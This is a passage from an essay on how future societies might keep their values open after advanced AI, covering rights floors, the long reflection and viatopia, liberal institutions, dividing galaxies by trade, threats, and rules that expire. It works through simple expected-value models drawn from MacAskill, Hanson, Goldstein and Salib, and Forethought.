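| Floor | Basic rights, or bans on certain weapons and on further lock-ins | Everything the rules don't forbid |
| Procedure | How people make and revise decisions | The decisions themselves |
| Division | Who starts with which resources | How owners use them, and who owns them after trade |
| Expiry | Rules for a limited term | Whether the rules continue |

### A floor of rights and bans

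A floor rules out the worst outcomes without choosing among the others. It could protect everyone from slavery and torture, or ban weapons capable of destroying civilisation. Without a floor, people in an open future can improve their values but also build something terrible.

Suppose an open future has a 20% chance of reaching an achievement level of 0.9, a 60% chance of 0.2 and a 20% chance of −0.1, a dystopia. A floor would raise the dystopia to 0.01, but it might forbid something that the best futures need. Someone with linear values should accept the floor only if it lowers the best outcome by less than 0.11. Someone with the exponential values from the earlier examples should accept it even if it cuts the best outcome from 0.9 to 0.2, because dystopia is so bad on that view that the floor would still raise the expected value from −0.49 to 0.82.

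Even a simple right can do harm when circumstances change. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib consider giving every AI system a vote. AI is cheap to copy and its makers can shape its preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that only do their owners' bidding, capping the total share of AI votes, or placing some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does. If an earlier generation had permanently guaranteed one vote to every mind, a cap on AI votes would be illegal, which is a reason to keep a permanent floor of rights narrow.

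A floor can also forbid further lock-ins. MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In the passages Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill's suggestions include protections for free speech and international rules against any one country becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market.

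Such rules could also apply to space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country or company to capture that energy might outgrow all its rivals without a war. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests restrictions that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. Countries might accept them now because almost nobody in government expects rapid expansion into space soon. He also suggests that new space laws make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

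Bans like these are attractive on both linear and concave views because they protect the opportunity to choose well later. In the earlier model of waiting, cutting the yearly chance of losing that opportunity from 2% to 0.2% raised the value of the best plan from 0.32 to 0.60.

### A procedure for finding better values

The long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted, would fix a way of deciding but leave the conclusions open. It would begin once society was safe from catastrophe, and people would put off irreversible actions until it was over.

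MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future is like. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose. It might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. These structures would also be hard to overturn. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* compares the idea to the US Constitutional Convention, which settled a process for making decisions and left room for experiment.

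He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look dystopian to later readers, and the piecemeal approach offers little help with questions such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

Formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Which societies qualify depends heavily on the value function. On the linear view, a society's possible futures must average an achievement level of at least 0.5, far above MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the future if humanity survives. On the exponential view, a society certain to reach just 0.035 qualifies. People who agree to aim for viatopia could therefore still disagree about whether their society is one.

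Hanson's main objection to the long reflection is the power it would require. In excerpts from his 2021 article in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it should be called "world government". People might also grow used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

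In his 2022 review, Hanson adds that any authority strong enough to run a long reflection or limit competition between nations might itself lock in values, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* includes world government among MacAskill's examples of value lock-in, so he does recognise a more general danger in central power. That makes it more important for him to explain who would enforce the reflection.

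The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry describes another criticism, that nobody could remove nearly all existential risk without first making the large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement that the reflection was supposed to postpone. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022) adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress if those who rarely have to solve practical problems stop noticing when their reasoning is bad.

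Some readers of the excerpts defended the idea. One argued that people might adapt to a static society more easily than Hanson expects, because most of human history was nearly static. The same reader added that even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unregulated economy of emulated minds to an endless reflection.

MacAskill's later version avoids some of these difficulties. He notes that superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly, so the reflection might not take long. A society would then have to hold back irreversible changes only briefly. Hanson himself allows that a society might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

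The acceptable risk of capture depends on the value function. Suppose that without protected reflection, the future has a 20% chance of reaching a value of 0.9 and otherwise reaches 0.2. Reflection would double the chance of 0.9 to 40%, but those who enforce it might seize control and leave a future worth 0.01. With linear values, reflection is worth having if the risk of capture is below 30%. With exponential values, the risk has to be below 0.5%, because a future at 0.2 already seems nearly ideal.

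People can accept a higher risk of capture if the unprotected future is dangerous. If reflection would also remove a 10% chance that the future ends up at 0.01 anyway, the acceptable risk of capture rises to 37% on the linear view and 10% on the exponential one. Someone with exponential values should therefore want a powerful guardian only if the danger it guards against is at least about as likely as the guardian's own corruption.

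### Adapting liberal institutions instead

Goldstein and Salib think that proposals like these sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. By liberalism they mean markets governed by democratic institutions. They point out that an economy growing by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to reflect for two centuries before changing that much would have to stop growing. If reflection can continue alongside growth, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, and it is unclear what the proposal adds.

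AI could do the reflecting in an hour, but it might reach conclusions that most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else, but it might persuade hardly anyone. These options leave out a more modest version that would need much less coercion, in which a society lets its economy grow and delays only a few irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems.

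Goldstein and Salib object to viatopia with an example. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth half of the maximum. Liberal institutions would instead produce 45% of the maximum for certain, just below MacAskill's threshold. If a failed seizure is worth nothing, the expected values are 10% and 45%, yet only the seizure could reach a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's approach would recommend. His definition doesn't imply that people should maximise their chance of crossing the threshold, so he could consistently prefer the liberal option. The example still gives a good reason not to treat the threshold as the goal.

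Part of Goldstein and Salib's positive case is that voters can correct errors. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government when things go badly. Regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights also keep any one institution from becoming dominant, which Goldstein and Salib note has never happened. They compare longtermists to Marx, who saw that industrialisation could push wages down and concentrate power but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond.

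The comparison is only partly reassuring. Industrial workers could strike because their employers needed them, whereas AI could make most workers unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib answer that politicians would still need votes and that governments would still depend on taxes paid by the citizens who owned the AI. Their answer holds only while elections decide who holds power. Voters may also fail to correct the suffering of digital minds that never complain, because they may not notice it or care about it.

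Markets have a similar limitation. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets serve people well even when those people are selfish, so good outcomes might not require moral progress. But the economic theorems they rely on measure welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences. Goldstein and Salib accept that a lock-in of bad values is more worrying if pleasure, art or friendship matters whether or not people want it.

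Liberal institutions are therefore easier to defend on concave views. If they reliably produced a future at 0.2, they would secure 98% of the maximum on the exponential view but only 20% on the linear one. Someone with linear values would need reason to think that voters and markets would eventually find the best uses of resources, which is harder to show.

### Dividing resources and trading

People who disagree about values could divide up the universe instead of settling on one use for all of it. Forethought considers a large group that would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of utilitarians. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other reachable galaxy, both get a future close to the best they can imagine.

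Suppose a satiable group and a linear group each own half of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. The satiable group values g well-used galaxies at g/(g + 0.01), so a single galaxy gives it 99% of the maximum. However, it has a 10% chance of losing everything in an attack. It offers the linear group all of its own galaxies except the Milky Way in return for protection that cuts this risk to 1%. Providing this protection uses up 1% of the linear group's galaxies.

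| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable group's galaxies | 10 billion | 1 |
| Satiable group's chance of staying safe | 90% | 99% |
| Satiable group's expected value | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Linear group's galaxies | 10 billion | 19.8 billion |

The satiable group gives up almost all its galaxies and is still better off. It should accept the trade if the protection raises its chance of staying safe to at least 91%.

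According to Forethought, groups could also trade because they value different places or natural features, differ in how soon they want things, or have different attitudes to risk. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two views. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings both blissful and wise.

Two groups with linear values that do not care how soon they get their resources have much less to gain from a deal. If both simply want as many galaxies as possible, one group's gain is the other's loss. If each would otherwise get half of the galaxies, both gain by using all of them for a hybrid of their aims that achieves 80% of the possible good on each view, but both lose if it achieves only 30%. Forethought expects most such hybrids to do badly, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. It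 adds that groups with similar values may have the least to trade. For example, two religions that value the worship of different gods would each gain more from a deal with environmentalists than from one with each other.

Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the total as fixed. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, they could exchange inventions and both reach more galaxies before the expansion of space puts those galaxies out of reach. This gain is real but does little for a small group. If the group that happens to have the right values owns 1% of the galaxies, and trade in technology increases everyone's output by a fifth, the group still controls only 1% of the larger total.

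On a linear view, the value of a division depends heavily on how much people with the right values control at the start. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10% of those whose preferences are roughly linear. If everyone starts with equal resources and the satiable groups sell nearly all of theirs, the altruists could end up with about 10% of the galaxies. They would still have to agree on how to use those galaxies.

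Goldstein and Salib argue that the initial shares also matter less if people trade freely. They would give out space resources as clear property rights of moderate size, even to whoever arrived first, and let markets move them to those who value them most. Rockefeller's early lead in oil didn't give his company control of the world market today, partly because the US government broke it up. But owners with linear values might never sell, and there may be no government strong enough to break up an owner that controls a galaxy.

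Several other things could prevent useful trades. If only a few people have power, perhaps none of them will hold the right values. Under majority rule, voters might ban something that matters little to most of them but a great deal to a minority. Forethought also notes that timing matters. Some people want ordinary comforts first and then as many resources as possible, so they might settle for the comforts today but would bargain for every extra galaxy once they were rich.

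### The danger of threats

The deal between the two groups looks less attractive if the satiable group fears an attack from its trading partner, because the deal would then be a protection racket. Forethought considers threats a serious danger in any world where groups with different values bargain. For instance, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources.

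Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose groups use 99% of resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit spent on a threat does 100 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The total is then 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Extortion is harmful even if nobody carries out a threat, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and so lose their resources to people who are more willing.

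Forethought thinks that if groups carry out threats with a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly-great future is likely only on views that put an upper limit on value, subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, and don't give bads much extra weight. If society can prevent threats, trade should lead to a mostly-great future on all the views Forethought considers except the linear ones. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

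A ban on threats would be a natural part of a floor, but Forethought isn't sure that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last. There is also little public research on threats. People who study them are reluctant to publish, because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

Division can also mean letting people sort themselves into communities. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the viatopia essay, mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different visions, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose a vision on others. MacAskill's own version relies on free choice to let the best societies win out over time. But people choose the society they would like to live in, which may not be the one that does the most good overall. Some members also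 can't easily leave, such as children and digital minds designed to stay.

### Rules that expire

A society that isn't ready to make a permanent choice can adopt rules that lapse unless people renew them. Forethought quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer "is an act of force and not of right". More recently, countries founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

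MacAskill recommends the same approach to AI rights, space resources and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI, because nobody yet knows the right answers. He suggests a term of perhaps twenty years, or one that ends after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. If AI thinks a thousand times faster than people, it could do in twenty years the thinking that would take a person 20,000 years.

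Expiry removes bad rules faster than good ones if people can tell them apart. Suppose a society votes every twenty years and has a 99% chance of renewing a good rule but only a 90% chance of renewing a bad one. After 200 years, the good rule has a 90% chance of still being in force and the bad one 35%. After a thousand years, the chances are 60% and 0.5%. But if a rule shapes the opinions of the people who vote on it, they may renew it almost automatically, even if it is bad.

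Expiry suits some rules better than others. On the same figures, a ban on torture would have a 40% chance of lapsing within a thousand years, which is alarming on a concave view because the ban prevents the worst outcomes. Losing a rule for sharing out star systems might matter little on that view. Someone with linear values has more reason to want the sharing rule to expire, since a mistaken division could waste most of the universe. But expiry helps only if people can still act differently afterwards, and a spacecraft sent to another galaxy at nearly the speed of light under a temporary licence won't come back when the licence ends.

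### Who writes the rules

All these arrangements need someone to enforce them, and even a procedure for keeping values open makes something permanent. Its designers have to decide who takes part and how it ends. If ending a long reflection requires 90% support, slightly more than 10% of people can prolong it indefinitely, as Hanson fears. If continuing it requires 90% support, slightly more than 10% can end it. With a simple majority, 51% could make choices that bind everyone else forever. None of these rules is neutral between people who want to act and people who want to wait.

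MacAskill writes that if some lock-in is unavoidable, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, although he would rather remove the risk altogether. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that this means acting as humanity's legislator without the consent of present or future people. He thinks real pluralism also has to tolerate closed-minded and morally cautious views, and that people who feel ignored will resist.

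A permanent commitment to open-mindedness also seems to undermine itself, because it closes the question of whether to stay open-minded. People who regard their scripture as final can't accept such a commitment as neutral. Defenders of the commitment could let later generations amend or abolish it, but one of those generations might then lock in something worse. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", with no final answer ever, but wasn't sure this was coherent. A society could at least let closed-minded communities govern themselves and restrict only what they impose on others, but a group that feels obliged to convert everyone would still find this unacceptable.

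The problem is more acute if a small group has to act before anyone has agreed on a procedure, perhaps because no one else can stop a catastrophe from AI. Arguably, the group should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that allows for moral growth, without entrenching the opinions of any company, country or generation. On this view, the group has done its job properly if the long-term result would have been the same whoever had acted.

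People who favour this approach think that doing nothing could be worse, and that a large committee would probably design the process badly. They are also fairly optimistic that anyone competent enough to make AI safe would be wise enough to give up control. This hope is doubtful, because technical skill doesn't guarantee humility and the most confident groups may be the first to act. Even a sincere group would partly determine the result by choosing the process, since different ways of reflecting can lead to different conclusions.

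The group could reduce its influence by making as few rules permanent as possible, and only ones its opponents would also accept. A permanent ban on engineered plagues would do little harm if it later proved unnecessary. But if the group permanently defined which beings count as people and got it wrong, it could exclude most of the minds that will ever exist.
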